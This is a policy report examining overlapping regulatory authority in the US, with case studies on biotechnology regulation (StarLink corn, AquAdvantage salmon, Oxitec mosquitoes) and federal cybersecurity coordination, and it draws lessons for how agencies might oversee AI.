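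Jacobs, in *The Statutory Separation of Powers*, takes a more favorable view of deliberately dividing power among agencies, comparing it to the Constitution's checks and balances. The division can keep one faction from controlling a policy. But Jacobs warns that Congress can't easily get the balance right in advance, and that the balance may shift as executive agencies try to expand their authority.

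### Coordination without a merger

Freeman and Rossi think coordination is usually a better answer than merging agencies. Mergers are hard to get through Congress, and the president cannot carry out a large one alone. A merger may also fail to end the disputes. Combining all the financial regulators, they argue, would turn disputes between agencies into disputes between divisions of one agency, and could destroy useful competition.

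They describe four kinds of tools:

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | One agency decides after hearing from another | Endangered Species Act |
| Agreement | Agencies divide the work or agree to share information | The more than 70 interagency agreements on food safety |
| Joint policymaking | Agencies write one rule together | Car standards from the EPA and the highway safety agency |
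| White House management | The president's staff reviews rules or runs a council | Review of major regulations by OMB |

Consultation requirements vary in strength. The federal pesticide law says only that the EPA "may consult" other agencies, which it could presumably do anyway. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency planning a major project must consult the government's wildlife agencies. It can reject their advice, but it then risks penalties and losing in court, so the advice often works as a veto.

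The June order's requirement to consult NIST on the classified tests is closer to the weak kind, because the order has no penalty for ignoring NIST's recommendations.

The car standards are a good example of a joint rule. After the Supreme Court's 2007 decision on greenhouse gases, the EPA had to regulate vehicle emissions while the highway safety agency still regulated fuel economy. Burning less fuel also emits less carbon dioxide, so a carmaker could have faced two sets of targets for nearly the same thing. In 2010 the agencies issued coordinated standards that a carmaker could meet with a single fleet. Freeman worked on energy and climate policy in the White House at the time, so she knew the subject well but was not neutral about it.

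*When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites research finding that agencies start most joint policymaking voluntarily. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials from several departments who met over lunch for 25 years to compare notes on regulation. Arrangements like this need few resources, but they depend on the people involved. If the White House had told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings, as Gold's sources said, CAISI could not have made one work.

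Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that coordination required by statute may also shield agencies from the president and make it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. Shah would keep the president involved, preferably from the start. Biber (2012), in a reply to Freeman and Rossi, expects the choice between combining decisions and splitting them to be a permanent problem.

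### How committees win new subjects

Committees overlap partly because they compete for new subjects, as the political scientist David King explains in *Turf Wars* (1997). He distinguishes jurisdiction written in the chamber's rules from what he calls common law jurisdiction, which committees build up through precedent.

A new issue usually falls between the subjects that a chamber's rules assign to committees. A committee that wants the issue starts by holding hearings, and its staff become experts. A member then introduces a bill worded to fit the committee's existing subjects. Once the committee gets that bill, precedent favors sending it later bills on the same issue. When the chamber eventually revises its rules, it mostly writes down the authority committees have already won.

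By this account, a hearing on AI may be worth holding even if it doesn't lead to a bill. For example, the House Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on state AI laws gave the subcommittee a record of work on the subject, though no public evidence shows that jurisdiction was a motive.

King saw an advantage in this competition. If one committee could block all others from an issue, it could also ignore the issue. Several ambitious committees will find new problems faster and hear from a wider range of witnesses than one would. This is Landau's argument applied to Congress, and it has the same weakness, because the committee that notices a problem still has to get the others to agree on a law.

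### More committees, less influence

More committees might give Congress more control over an agency, since each can investigate it, question its nominees or threaten its budget. But the committees might also get in each other's way. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) tested this in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* by asking the officials who run federal programs.

The survey went to 6,690 federal executives and program managers in 2007 and 2008, when a Democratic Congress faced President George W. Bush, a Republican in his second term. About a third of them answered, 2,225 people from 128 agencies and bureaus. In January 2027 a Democratic Congress will again face a Republican president in his second term.

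The survey asked respondents how much influence various groups had over policy decisions in their agency. Clinton and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of congressional committees from the same person's rating of the White House. The difference could range from -4, for total domination by Congress, to +4, for total domination by the White House. Respondents also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from none, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, or nine or more. The most common answer was 3–4.

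Across 95 agencies, the president had more influence relative to Congress over agencies that more committees oversaw. Each step up in the number of committees, such as from 1–2 to 3–4, was associated with a rise of 0.22 points in the president's relative influence, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Going from no committees to nine or more was like moving from equal influence to a president with "a good bit" and a Congress with only "some".

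The standard error of the 0.22 estimate was 0.11, so the true figure could be close to zero or about twice as large. The study used a 10% significance threshold, which is looser than the usual 5%. But among people within the same agency, each extra step was also associated with a rise of 0.07 to 0.08 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation, with a standard error of only 0.03.

An agency with many overseers may differ from others in ways that also favor the president. Clinton and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of policy areas an agency worked in, its importance to Bush's agenda, its ideology and several other traits, and still found that more committees went with greater presidential influence relative to Congress. Independent commissions were the largest exception to presidential influence, scoring 0.78 points further toward Congress than other agencies. That difference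 equals the effect of about three and a half steps in the number of committees.

Causation could also run the other way, if committees rushed to oversee agencies that the president had already taken over. Clinton and colleagues found little sign of this. Officials who said White House involvement was growing did not report oversight by more committees. The chambers' rules also largely fix committee jurisdictions in the short run.

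Committees might lose influence because they disagree, or because coordinating them takes too much time and effort. To compare these explanations, Clinton and colleagues looked more closely at 30 agencies. Officials named an average of 11 committees per agency, and 21 for the Agriculture Department. In 25 of the 30 cases, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency's career staff and at least one was more conservative. The number of committees had a detectable effect on influence, but the spread of their views did not. This slightly favors the coordination explanation, though the sample was too small to settle the question.

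Clinton and colleagues found the same result when they compared the president with the Democratic majority instead of with the committees, so party leaders do not seem to have solved the problem by speaking for everyone.

The study covers only one Congress, under divided government, and it measures what officials believed about influence, not how often Congress got its way. A weaker position relative to the president also does not mean that Congress had no influence. Individual members may gain from overlapping authority, since a seat on an overseeing committee helps them win money and favors for their districts. They have little reason to give that up to help Congress as a whole bargain with the president.

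For AI, the effect would probably be modest. If Congress cut the number of committees overseeing the commerce secretary's work on AI from five to one or two, and this had the effect the study found across agencies, influence would shift toward Congress by 0.44 points on the study's nine-point scale.

### When overlap should help and when it should hurt

Overlapping authority is most useful for finding problems. It should help if agencies have different information or methods and a warning from any one of them reaches someone who can act on it. The NSA and CAISI partly meet these conditions, because the NSA has intelligence on foreign hackers and CAISI has agreements with developers. But the June order set no procedure for disputed findings, so a correct warning might not lead to action.

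Someone also has to check that each agency is doing its share. The slacking Ting describes is worst when superiors see only the combined result and cannot tell which agency did the work. Separate reports from each agency would help, even if only members of Congress with security clearances could read them. Secret tests make slacking harder to spot, and CAISI's silence about American models has removed one of the few outside comparisons.

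Overlap is likely to do harm where every agency has to approve, most products are safe and delay is expensive. It is also likely to do harm where several agencies have a power but none is required to use it. Naming a lead agency and giving it a deadline would solve much of the second problem, and other agencies could keep their right to investigate.

A congressional committee can hold a hearing, demand documents or publicize a danger on its own, so having several is useful when a technology is new and members do not yet know what to worry about. But passing a law or resisting a president takes joint action, which each additional committee makes harder.

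## Biotechnology: one technology divided among existing regulators

In June 1986 the Reagan administration decided that the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) would regulate genetic engineering under the laws they already had. Genetic engineering lets scientists move genes from one organism to another. The administration did not ask Congress for a new law or create a new agency. The arrangement is still in force forty years later, which makes it one of the longest trials of dividing a new technology among existing regulators.

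### The 1986 framework

A White House working group took up the question of how to regulate biotechnology in the spring of 1984, and answered it with the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). The group preferred existing laws partly because they could protect the public and give companies some certainty sooner than new legislation could. It also saw no single law that would fit, because engineered products would include drugs, foods, crops and pesticides, which different agencies already regulated. In a June 1986 statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986), the White House said it expected biotechnology to become "a major industrial force".

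The framework's main principle is that agencies should regulate the product, not the process that made it. A product's use decides which agency handles it. Insulin from engineered bacteria is a drug, so the FDA reviews it much as it would review insulin from pigs. A rule based on process would instead single out everything made by genetic engineering, whether a medicine or a tomato.

| Product | Lead agency | Also involved |
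|---|---|---|
| Human drugs and medical devices | FDA | None |
| Food and food additives | FDA | USDA's food inspectors, for meat and poultry |
| Plants and animals | USDA | FDA, for food uses |
| Microbes released as pesticides | EPA | USDA, if the microbe could harm plants or livestock |
| Other engineered microbes in closed facilities | EPA | None |

Some of these assignments stretched the old laws. The EPA regulated many engineered microbes under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a 1976 law on industrial chemicals, so it had to treat living things that reproduce as if they were new chemicals.

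A single product could also fall under several agencies. Corn that makes its own insecticide is a crop, a pesticide and a food, so all three agencies help review it. Under the framework, such products would have a lead agency and coordinated reviews of "comparable rigor", and the agencies agreed to let their scientists take part in one another's reviews. A new committee of agency officials would try to keep definitions consistent. But as Hoffmann (1989) explained, the committee was weaker than the board the White House had first proposed. It could advise and coordinate, but it could not supervise the agencies or review their decisions.

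In 1987, Fogelman pointed out that Congress had designed none of these laws for biotechnology and that they left both overlaps and gaps. Fogelman also expected forum shopping, where a developer picks the agency likely to approve an experiment fastest. Speed mattered for outdoor trials because a short delay could mean waiting a year for the right weather.

### StarLink corn

In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a corn engineered to make an insect-killing protein called Cry9C, for animal feed and industrial uses but not for human food. Cry9C broke down more slowly in digestion tests than similar proteins, and the EPA could not rule out that it would cause allergies. Farmers were supposed to keep StarLink apart from food corn, and the EPA relied on the developer to make sure they did.

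In September 2000 a coalition of environmental and consumer groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and the developer, by then called Aventis CropScience, gave up StarLink's registration within weeks. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of American corn land. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that Cry9C had caused them. In 2001 the EPA said it would stop approving crops for feed alone when they might also end up in food.

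The EPA approved the corn only for feed because of scientific doubt. The restriction then failed mostly because American grain elevators mix corn from many farms and wind carries pollen between fields. A single biotechnology agency that approved the same corn on the same terms would have had the same problem.

Divided authority did make the failure harder to notice. The EPA set the condition but did not inspect grain shipments. The USDA had cleared StarLink for unrestricted planting in 1998 and had no further control over it. The FDA enforces limits on pesticide residues in food but was not routinely testing for Cry9C. Each agency had done its part of the review, but none was checking whether the corn stayed out of food, and private groups were the ones who discovered that it had not.

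### AquAdvantage salmon

The AquAdvantage salmon is an Atlantic salmon with a growth hormone gene from a larger Pacific species, and it reaches market size in about half the usual time. Its developer, which later became AquaBounty, opened a file with the FDA in 1995. The FDA approved the fish in November 2015.

One agency, the FDA, handled the application, so divided authority explains little of those twenty years. The 1986 chart had listed a different agency as the lead for animals, but the FDA claimed the salmon under its power over animal drugs, reasoning that the inserted gene changes how the animal's body works, as a drug does. It did not publish guidance explaining this approach until 2009. In 2010 FDA staff concluded that the fish was safe to eat and unlikely to harm the environment, but approval took another five years. Members of Congress from Alaska and other fishing states fought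 it, and environmental groups worried that escaped fish would harm wild salmon.

Congress then kept the salmon off the market. A December 2015 spending law barred the FDA from allowing imports of the fish, which AquaBounty was raising abroad, until the agency had settled how sellers should label it. In 2016 Congress gave the USDA authority over labeling engineered food, so the FDA had to wait for the USDA's rule. The FDA lifted the import ban in March 2019. Divided authority lengthened this part of the delay, but only because Congress had made labeling a condition of sale.

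Fishing and environmental groups sued the FDA over its approval of AquaBounty's genetically engineered salmon. A federal judge in California upheld the agency's power to regulate engineered animals in 2019. In November 2020 the same judge ruled that the FDA had not properly studied what would happen if escaped salmon established themselves in the wild, but left the approval in place while the agency redid its analysis. Because the government regulated the fish under a drug law, the ecological question went to an agency that knows much more about food safety than about wild salmon. AquaBounty sold its first American-raised salmon in 2021 and announced in December 2024 that it was closing its last fish farm.

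### The engineered mosquito

The company Oxitec engineers male mosquitoes of the species that spreads dengue. Males do not bite, and when they mate with wild females, an inserted gene kills the offspring before they mature, so the population shrinks. In *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), an advisory body that Congress created, blames changes of jurisdiction for delaying American approval of the mosquitoes by more than ten years.

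| Years | Agency | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | USDA | Oxitec applied for field trials, and the USDA passed the case to the FDA |
| 2011–2016 | FDA | The FDA assessed the environmental risks and cleared a trial in Florida |
| 2017 | FDA and EPA | The FDA moved mosquitoes of this kind to the EPA |
| 2018–2020 | EPA | Oxitec applied again, and the EPA granted a trial permit |
| 2021–2024 | EPA | Oxitec ran field trials |

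The FDA had treated the mosquito, like the salmon, as an animal containing a drug. But a product that reduces the number of insects is also a pesticide, and the EPA regulates pesticides. In October 2017 the FDA announced that mosquitoes meant to control a mosquito population were pesticides, while those meant to prevent disease would still be drugs. People want fewer of these mosquitoes mostly to reduce dengue, so a company can influence which agency regulates its product by how it describes the product's purpose.

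The two transfers account for less of the delay than NSCEB suggests. The first took about a year. The second added at most three years and nine months, from August 2016, when the FDA cleared the Florida trial, to May 2020, when the EPA granted its permit. Some of that time had other causes. In November 2016 voters in Key Haven, the neighborhood where Oxitec planned the trial, opposed it in a nonbinding referendum, although the county as a whole voted in favor. Oxitec also withdrew its first EPA application and applied again with a newer strain. The longest step was a five-year assessment that the FDA alone was in charge of.

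Brazil, which NSCEB offers as a contrast, took nine years to approve commercial sale of the mosquitoes, so regulators may need a long time for the first insect of its kind. A better comparison in NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) is with similar mosquitoes modified without biotechnology, which the EPA regulated throughout and approved in five years. Settled jurisdiction probably helped, though those mosquitoes also raised fewer new scientific questions.

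A review by several agencies is not always slow. In the 1990s, a virus was destroying Hawaii's papayas, and scientists engineered a variety resistant to it. The USDA, the EPA and the FDA all reviewed the papaya and finished within two years, according to NSCEB. Farmers could plant it commercially in 1998. The papaya needed review by more agencies than the salmon did, but each agency knew which part of the review was its own.

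### Two updates and a failed rule

The White House revised the framework in 1992 and 2017. In the 1992 policy, it told agencies to use their discretion to regulate a product only if it posed an unreasonable risk, not merely because it was genetically engineered.

The National Science and Technology Council's *Clarifying Current Roles and Responsibilities Described in the Coordinated Framework* traces the second revision to a July 2015 memorandum directing the three agencies to update the framework and write a long-term strategy. The White House's *Building on 30 Years of Experience to Prepare for the Future* (2016) acknowledged that the system was challenging, "especially for small companies". The final version, published in January 2017, explained more clearly which agency handled what, but like the 1992 policy, it could not change the laws behind those assignments. Nine months later, responsibility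 for regulating the mosquito moved to the EPA.

The USDA, meanwhile, had moved away from the principle of regulating products, not processes. It has authority over plant pests, organisms that damage plants, and from 1987 it reviewed engineered plants if they were made using one. Most were, because the usual way to insert a gene relied on a bacterium that causes plant disease. But the use of a plant pest was a poor indicator of the finished plant's risk, and newer methods did not need the bacterium. In 2016 the USDA told a Pennsylvania scientist that it would not review a gene-edited mushroom that resists browning.

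The USDA took sixteen years to replace these rules, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024). The department announced its plans in 2004. A 2008 proposal drew more than 88,000 comments, and the department withdrew it seven years later. It withdrew a second proposal in 2017, less than a year after publishing it. In May 2020 it adopted a rule that exempted, among others, engineered plants that conventional breeding could also have produced.

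Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024 the court vacated (canceled) the rule. The judge found two main faults. First, the USDA had argued in earlier proposals that it needed to use its separate power over harmful weeds because its existing rules could miss some risky plants, but the final rule dropped that idea without addressing those concerns. Second, the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could produce assumed that conventionally bred crops posed acceptable risks. A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study had rejected that assumption, and the USDA did not respond to the study.

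NSCEB cites this ruling, along with the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, as a reason to doubt agencies' power to interpret old laws. That somewhat misdescribes the problem. The court agreed with the USDA that Congress had left it free to decide whether to use its power over weeds, but faulted the department for explaining its choices badly. A better-explained version of the rule might survive. A single department wrote the rule, over sixteen years, so divided authority had nothing to do with its failure.

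The USDA returned to its older procedures between January and March 2025, according to *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, from the department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Under those procedures, developers can petition to free a plant from regulation. *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that APHIS announced on August 28, 2026 that it had deregulated a chestnut tree engineered to tolerate blight. In November it announced a petition for an engineered corn, according to *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026).

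The European Union, long stricter than the United States, has since loosened its law, adopting streamlined approvals for gene-edited plants in June (Davies, 2026, *EU passes gene editing regulation*).

### The commission and its proposed office

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) as an independent legislative-branch commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, according to a 2025 Congressional Research Service report of the same name. Two senators and two House members sit on it, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs it.

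In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) reported that more than 15 federal offices and programs help regulate biotechnology, and that none has the power to settle disputes over who is in charge. Developers told the commission that they often could not find out which agency would regulate a product. Once they did, they might have to give several agencies similar information on different schedules. They also complained about full reviews of familiar products. For example, regulators have approved apples and potatoes that resist browning, but a pear with the same trait would probably need another full review. Agencies were also short of staff and had growing backlogs.

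Only the first two complaints are about divided authority. NSCEB traces the repeated reviews to statutes that make agencies judge each product separately, and a merged agency with too few scientists would also have a backlog. Staffing has probably worsened since the commission finished its work. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that NSCEB completed the report before the Trump administration pushed out a quarter of the FDA's staff. The commission also aimed to keep the United States ahead of China, and it drew its list of regulatory problems from product developers, who bear the burden of reviews directly and have less reason to focus on the harms reviews prevent.

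NSCEB's main remedy is a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. The president would appoint its director, who would also hold a post in OMB overseeing agencies' biotechnology spending. A deputy director would work with the FDA, the USDA and the EPA to write agreements showing, for each type of product, which agency handles each step and how long it should take. The agencies would keep all their regulatory powers. If they could not agree, the part of OMB that reviews regulations would decide. NSCEB also wants Congress to amend the underlying laws to specify which agency is responsible for each type of product.

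The 1986 committee lacked the power to break ties. An office with that power could have decided in 2010 whether Oxitec's mosquito was a pesticide. It would have helped much less with the salmon, whose twenty-year review took place within one agency, or with the USDA's failed rule.

The commission's January 2026 paper goes further, recommending that Congress require other agencies to defer to the lead agency. For instance, the EPA could accept the USDA's findings on whether a product harms species it is not aimed at. Developers would save time, but the government would lose a second review that might catch something the USDA missed. Deference is easier to defend for a familiar crop than for a new kind of organism.

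Young and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to create the office in April 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the U.S. Senate's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* (2025). In June 2026 NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026) reported that members of both chambers had introduced the proposal, but that the country still had no national biotechnology strategy. That month Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican who sits on the commission, submitted the bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists sponsors from both parties. In early December Congress was still working on the defense bill and had not created the office.

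Other parts of the commission's program have gone further. By January 2026, according to NSCEB (2026), 21 provisions reflecting its recommendations had become law and the White House had acted on nine recommendations. In April the FDA proposed changes to clinical trials, which NSCEB (2026) welcomed. In June the Department of Health and Human Services proposed speeding up trials, according to FDD's *HHS Proposes Clinical Trial Reform To Catch Chinese Biotech Sector* (2026). Both proposals concern medical products, which the FDA already regulates largely alone.

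Progress between agencies has been slower. A House spending committee's report this year directs the USDA, the EPA and the FDA to develop a joint way of reviewing products built on the same organism, according to NSCEB (2026). Regulators could then assess the organism once and review each new trait separately.

The commission said in September that its legal authority expires on December 31 (NSCEB 2026). The proposed office will therefore lose its main institutional advocate just before the new Congress meets, though Young will still be in the Senate.

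### The case for the framework

Defenders of the framework can point out that a large industry grew up under it, and that the government didn't have to spend years setting up a new agency. American farmers now plant engineered varieties on more than 90% of their corn, soybean and cotton land, and engineered cells make many of the most widely used modern medicines. In 2016 the National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from engineered crops was less safe than food from conventional ones.

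The agencies also brought expertise that a new regulator would have had to build. The FDA already knew how to test whether a drug worked, and the EPA knew how to evaluate a pesticide. A biotechnology agency would have needed experts on medicines, crops and insects, who would have had more in common with colleagues at the older agencies than with one another. Even critics of the system tend to want to keep its basic design. NSCEB found that developers and others "overwhelmingly support" the framework and its focus on products.

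This does not prove that the division caused the growth. Scientific talent, investors and patents would have helped the industry under most systems, and nobody can observe the United States with a single biotechnology agency. The success is also uneven. Big companies selling a few major crops can afford several reviews because they spread the cost over millions of acres, while a university with a disease-resistant tree has no such option. The record also leaves out the products that small developers gave up on, so the framework may look better than it was.

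Still, the StarLink, salmon and mosquito cases support the defenders more than the critics on one point. Only the mosquito lost years mainly because agencies had to sort out who was responsible for it, and even there the transfers between agencies explain less than half of the wait. Old statutes, slow reviews and political opposition would have hindered a single agency too.

### Dividing a technology by its products

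Dividing regulation by product works best when regulators can tell in advance what a product is for and can expect it to stay in that use. Insulin meets both conditions. The genetically engineered mosquito did not meet the first, because it was a drug under one law and a pesticide under another. StarLink corn was approved only for animal feed but got into human food, so it did not stay in its intended use.

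A general-purpose AI model fails both. A developer releases it for thousands of uses at once, and customers find more. The developer can forbid some uses in its terms of service, but like the EPA's rule that StarLink was only for animals, those terms depend heavily on people who have little reason to enforce them. The 1986 working group's argument still applies to finished AI products, such as software that reads scans, but much less well to the underlying model.

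Biotechnology also started with stronger laws than AI has. The EPA and the FDA could keep new pesticides and drugs off the market until they had reviewed them, and the USDA required permission to plant many engineered crops outdoors. The main gap was in food from engineered plants, where developers consult the FDA voluntarily. Because of these requirements, confusion over jurisdiction usually delayed a product, as it did the mosquito, but most AI products can stay on sale while agencies argue over who is responsible for them.

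## Cybersecurity: lead agencies and a White House coordinator

The biotechnology commission wants a White House office that can get agencies to agree on who handles what. Congress created a similar office for cybersecurity in 2021, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), and a dedicated agency in 2018, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Yet a bank that suffers a serious hack still has to report it to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline.

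### A post the White House could abolish

Putting one agency in charge of cybersecurity is hard because a single attack can be a crime and an act of espionage, and can also shut down a pipeline. The FBI investigates hackers, the NSA spies on foreign ones, and the Department of Homeland Security helps victims repair their systems. In 2016 President Obama issued a directive dividing the response to major attacks along these lines. The Justice Department, acting mainly through the FBI, would lead the investigation, Homeland Security would lead help for victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lead intelligence work.

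An official on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates defense and foreign policy for the president, kept these agencies working together. Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, traces the arrangement to George W. Bush, who put one person in the White House in charge of cyber initiatives. Obama revived the role in 2009 under the title "cybersecurity coordinator." The coordinator could call agencies to a meeting and speak for the president, but no statute established the position, and it did not require Senate confirmation.

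In May 2018 John Bolton, who had become President Trump's national security adviser a month earlier, abolished the coordinator post, which he could do without Congress's approval. The NSC said that two senior directors on its staff could do the work, and that the change would remove a layer of management. Representatives Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Ted Lieu responded with a bill to create a permanent White House office, but it did not pass.

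### A lead agency for part of the field

Congress created CISA in November 2018 by turning an existing directorate of Homeland Security into an agency. The law gave that workforce a clearer name and mission but little new power.

CISA's strongest power covers the government's own networks. Under a 2014 law, Homeland Security can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. In December 2020, after Russian hackers broke into government networks through software made by SolarWinds, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products. It could not give the same order to the Pentagon or to SolarWinds' private customers.

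CISA is the lead agency for federal civilian networks, but elsewhere its role is mostly to warn and advise. Private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure, such as banks, power grids and hospitals, and for many industries the government's main contact is another department. The Treasury is the main contact for banks, the Energy Department for power companies, and the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals. Many of these industries also have regulators with their own security rules.

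The statute also does not stop the president from firing CISA's director. Trump fired the first director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020, after the agency contradicted his claims of fraud in that month's election.

### The Solarium Commission and the law of 2021

Congress had meanwhile set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, named after a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies toward the Soviet Union. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, led the commission, and Langevin was a member.

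The commission's March 2020 report found that the government was too slow and too divided to defend the country against cyberattacks. For the executive branch, it mainly proposed strengthening CISA and putting a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director in the White House, above the agencies. CISA would do the daily work of defending civilian networks, and the director would keep the whole government to one strategy.

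Congress created the director's post in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, along with enacting more than two dozen of the commission's other recommendations. Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, and Congress completed its override on January 1, 2021. The commission probably benefited from having four serving members of Congress, who could press for its proposals in a bill that was almost certain to pass.

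### What the Director can and cannot do

The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* section places the director's office in the Executive Office of the President. The director needs Senate confirmation but serves at the president's pleasure. The White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director* page calls the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security* lists other duties, including reviewing budgets and leading the planning for major cyberattacks.

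The statute pairs most of these duties with a limit. In particular, nothing in it changes the authority of any agency head.

| Subject | What the Director can do | What the Director cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Review agencies' yearly proposals and tell agency heads whether they fit the national strategy | Block a proposal or move money |
| Plans | Lead the coordination of the strategy and assess how well agencies carry it out | Order an agency to do its part |
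| Agencies | Recommend changes to their organization, staffing and policies | Impose those changes |
| Regulations | Work with OMB, the Attorney General, CISA and others to streamline them | Write, amend or veto another agency's rule |
| Major attacks | Prepare a government-wide response for the president's approval | Direct a criminal investigation, a military operation or an intelligence operation |

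The National Cyber Director has less power over agency budgets than Congress gave the White House drug policy director, who certifies whether agencies are asking for enough money to carry out the national drug strategy. In 1997, the drug policy director refused to certify the Pentagon's request. If the National Cyber Director objects to a budget, the agency head can still send it to OMB.

The National Cyber Director may still influence agency spending through OMB. Since 2022, the director and OMB have jointly sent agencies a yearly memorandum on which cybersecurity spending to put first. Agencies have good reason to follow it because OMB decides what goes into the president's budget. The director has this influence only as long as OMB cooperates.

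John Costello and Mark Montgomery, both former Solarium Commission staff members, saw the problem at the start. In a passage Frazier quotes, they wrote that the law gave the director "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". The director's influence would depend on being close to the president and trusted by the president.

### Two cyber offices in one White House

The new office overlapped with the NSC staff from the beginning. President Biden appointed Anne Neuberger as deputy national security adviser for cyber in January 2021, months before nominating anyone as National Cyber Director. In May, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the East Coast, and Neuberger helped run the response. The first director, Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, took office in July. The office did not get a proper budget until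 November, when Congress gave it $21 million.

In principle, the NSC staff handled intelligence, diplomacy and operations against foreign hackers, while ONCD worked on long-term strategy and on defending networks at home. Ransomware involves both offices, since the gangs are usually abroad and their victims are often American hospitals or schools.

The statute does little to settle the boundary between the director and the national security adviser. It leaves the adviser's role intact and requires the two to work together on plans for major attacks. The director may attend NSC meetings if the president allows it.

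Both offices were also involved in regulation. Neuberger encouraged agencies to set minimum security rules for pipelines, railroads and other industries. ONCD supported such rules too, and then had to look for ways to reconcile them.

### Counting the reports

Rules on reporting cyberattacks are a good test of coordination because someone has counted them. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022, required CISA to write one broad reporting rule for critical infrastructure. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a council of agencies to compare existing rules.

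The department published the results in September 2023. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), by the law firm Wiley, reports that 22 federal agencies had 52 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, 45 in effect and the rest proposed. Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days, and some rules required reports only "promptly" or "without delay". Agencies also disagreed about what counted as an incident and how companies should submit reports.

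Robert Silvers, the council's chair, said in Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023) that "everybody is desperate for some harmonization and standardization here."

Whenever a company had to report the same incident to more than one agency, the council counted it as duplication. This definition is broad, since two agencies may want different information. But some duplication was real, and some occurred within a single agency. Certain communications companies, for instance, had to file two reports on one incident with the FCC, so putting one agency in charge would not by itself have removed the second report.

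A newer count, GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), found 48 federal regulations from 27 agencies that require private companies to report incidents. GAO mostly counted parts of the federal rulebook, while the council counted reporting requirements, so comparing the totals does not show whether the number has grown. GAO found the regulations partly through keyword searches, and it calls the overlaps only "potentially" duplicative because it did not check how often one company reports the same attack twice.

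### One bank, several clocks

Suppose a national bank belongs to a publicly traded holding company. On a Monday morning, hackers copy customer records and freeze the payment system the whole group uses. At noon, managers determine the attack is serious enough to report to bank regulators. On Wednesday, executives decide it is material, meaning investors would consider it important. On Thursday at 3 p.m., the bank pays a ransom.

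| Recipient | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for the bank | Monday's determination | 36 hours, at midnight on Tuesday |
| Federal Reserve, for the holding company | The same determination | 36 hours, at midnight on Tuesday |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in a public filing | Wednesday's decision that the attack is material | Four business days, on the following Tuesday |
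| Treasury, in a suspicious activity report | Monday's discovery | 30 days, or up to 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect |
| CISA, under its pending rule | A reasonable belief that a covered attack occurred, here at noon on Monday | 72 hours, at noon on Thursday |
| CISA, under its pending rule | Thursday's ransom payment | 24 hours, at 3 p.m. on Friday |

The bank and its parent already report to four federal agencies, and CISA's rule would add a fifth. They may also have to notify customers and state officials. In discussions with GAO, several participants from different industries said that time spent on reports left less time for dealing with the attack.

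These reports serve different purposes, however. The bank regulators want an early warning that a bank may stop working, and a phone call or email is enough. The SEC filing is for investors, so it has to be public. The suspicious activity report is for investigators, and the law makes it confidential. CISA wants technical details that could help it warn other possible victims. One form could cover some of this, but the public SEC filing and the confidential suspicious activity report would have to stay separate.

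A hospital has fewer federal rules to follow but a wider gap between deadlines. If a breach exposes the medical records of 500 or more people, the hospital has up to 60 days to tell the Department of Health and Human Services. CISA's rule would require a report within 72 hours if the attack was serious enough. The health department is mainly concerned with patients' privacy, and it can take weeks to find out whose records hackers saw. CISA's deadline is short because a warning to other hospitals is much less useful after two months.

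### The law meant to unify reporting

Under CIRCIA, a company need not report to CISA if another agency legally requires it to report substantially similar information on a substantially similar schedule. The other agency must also have an agreement to share the report with CISA (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*).

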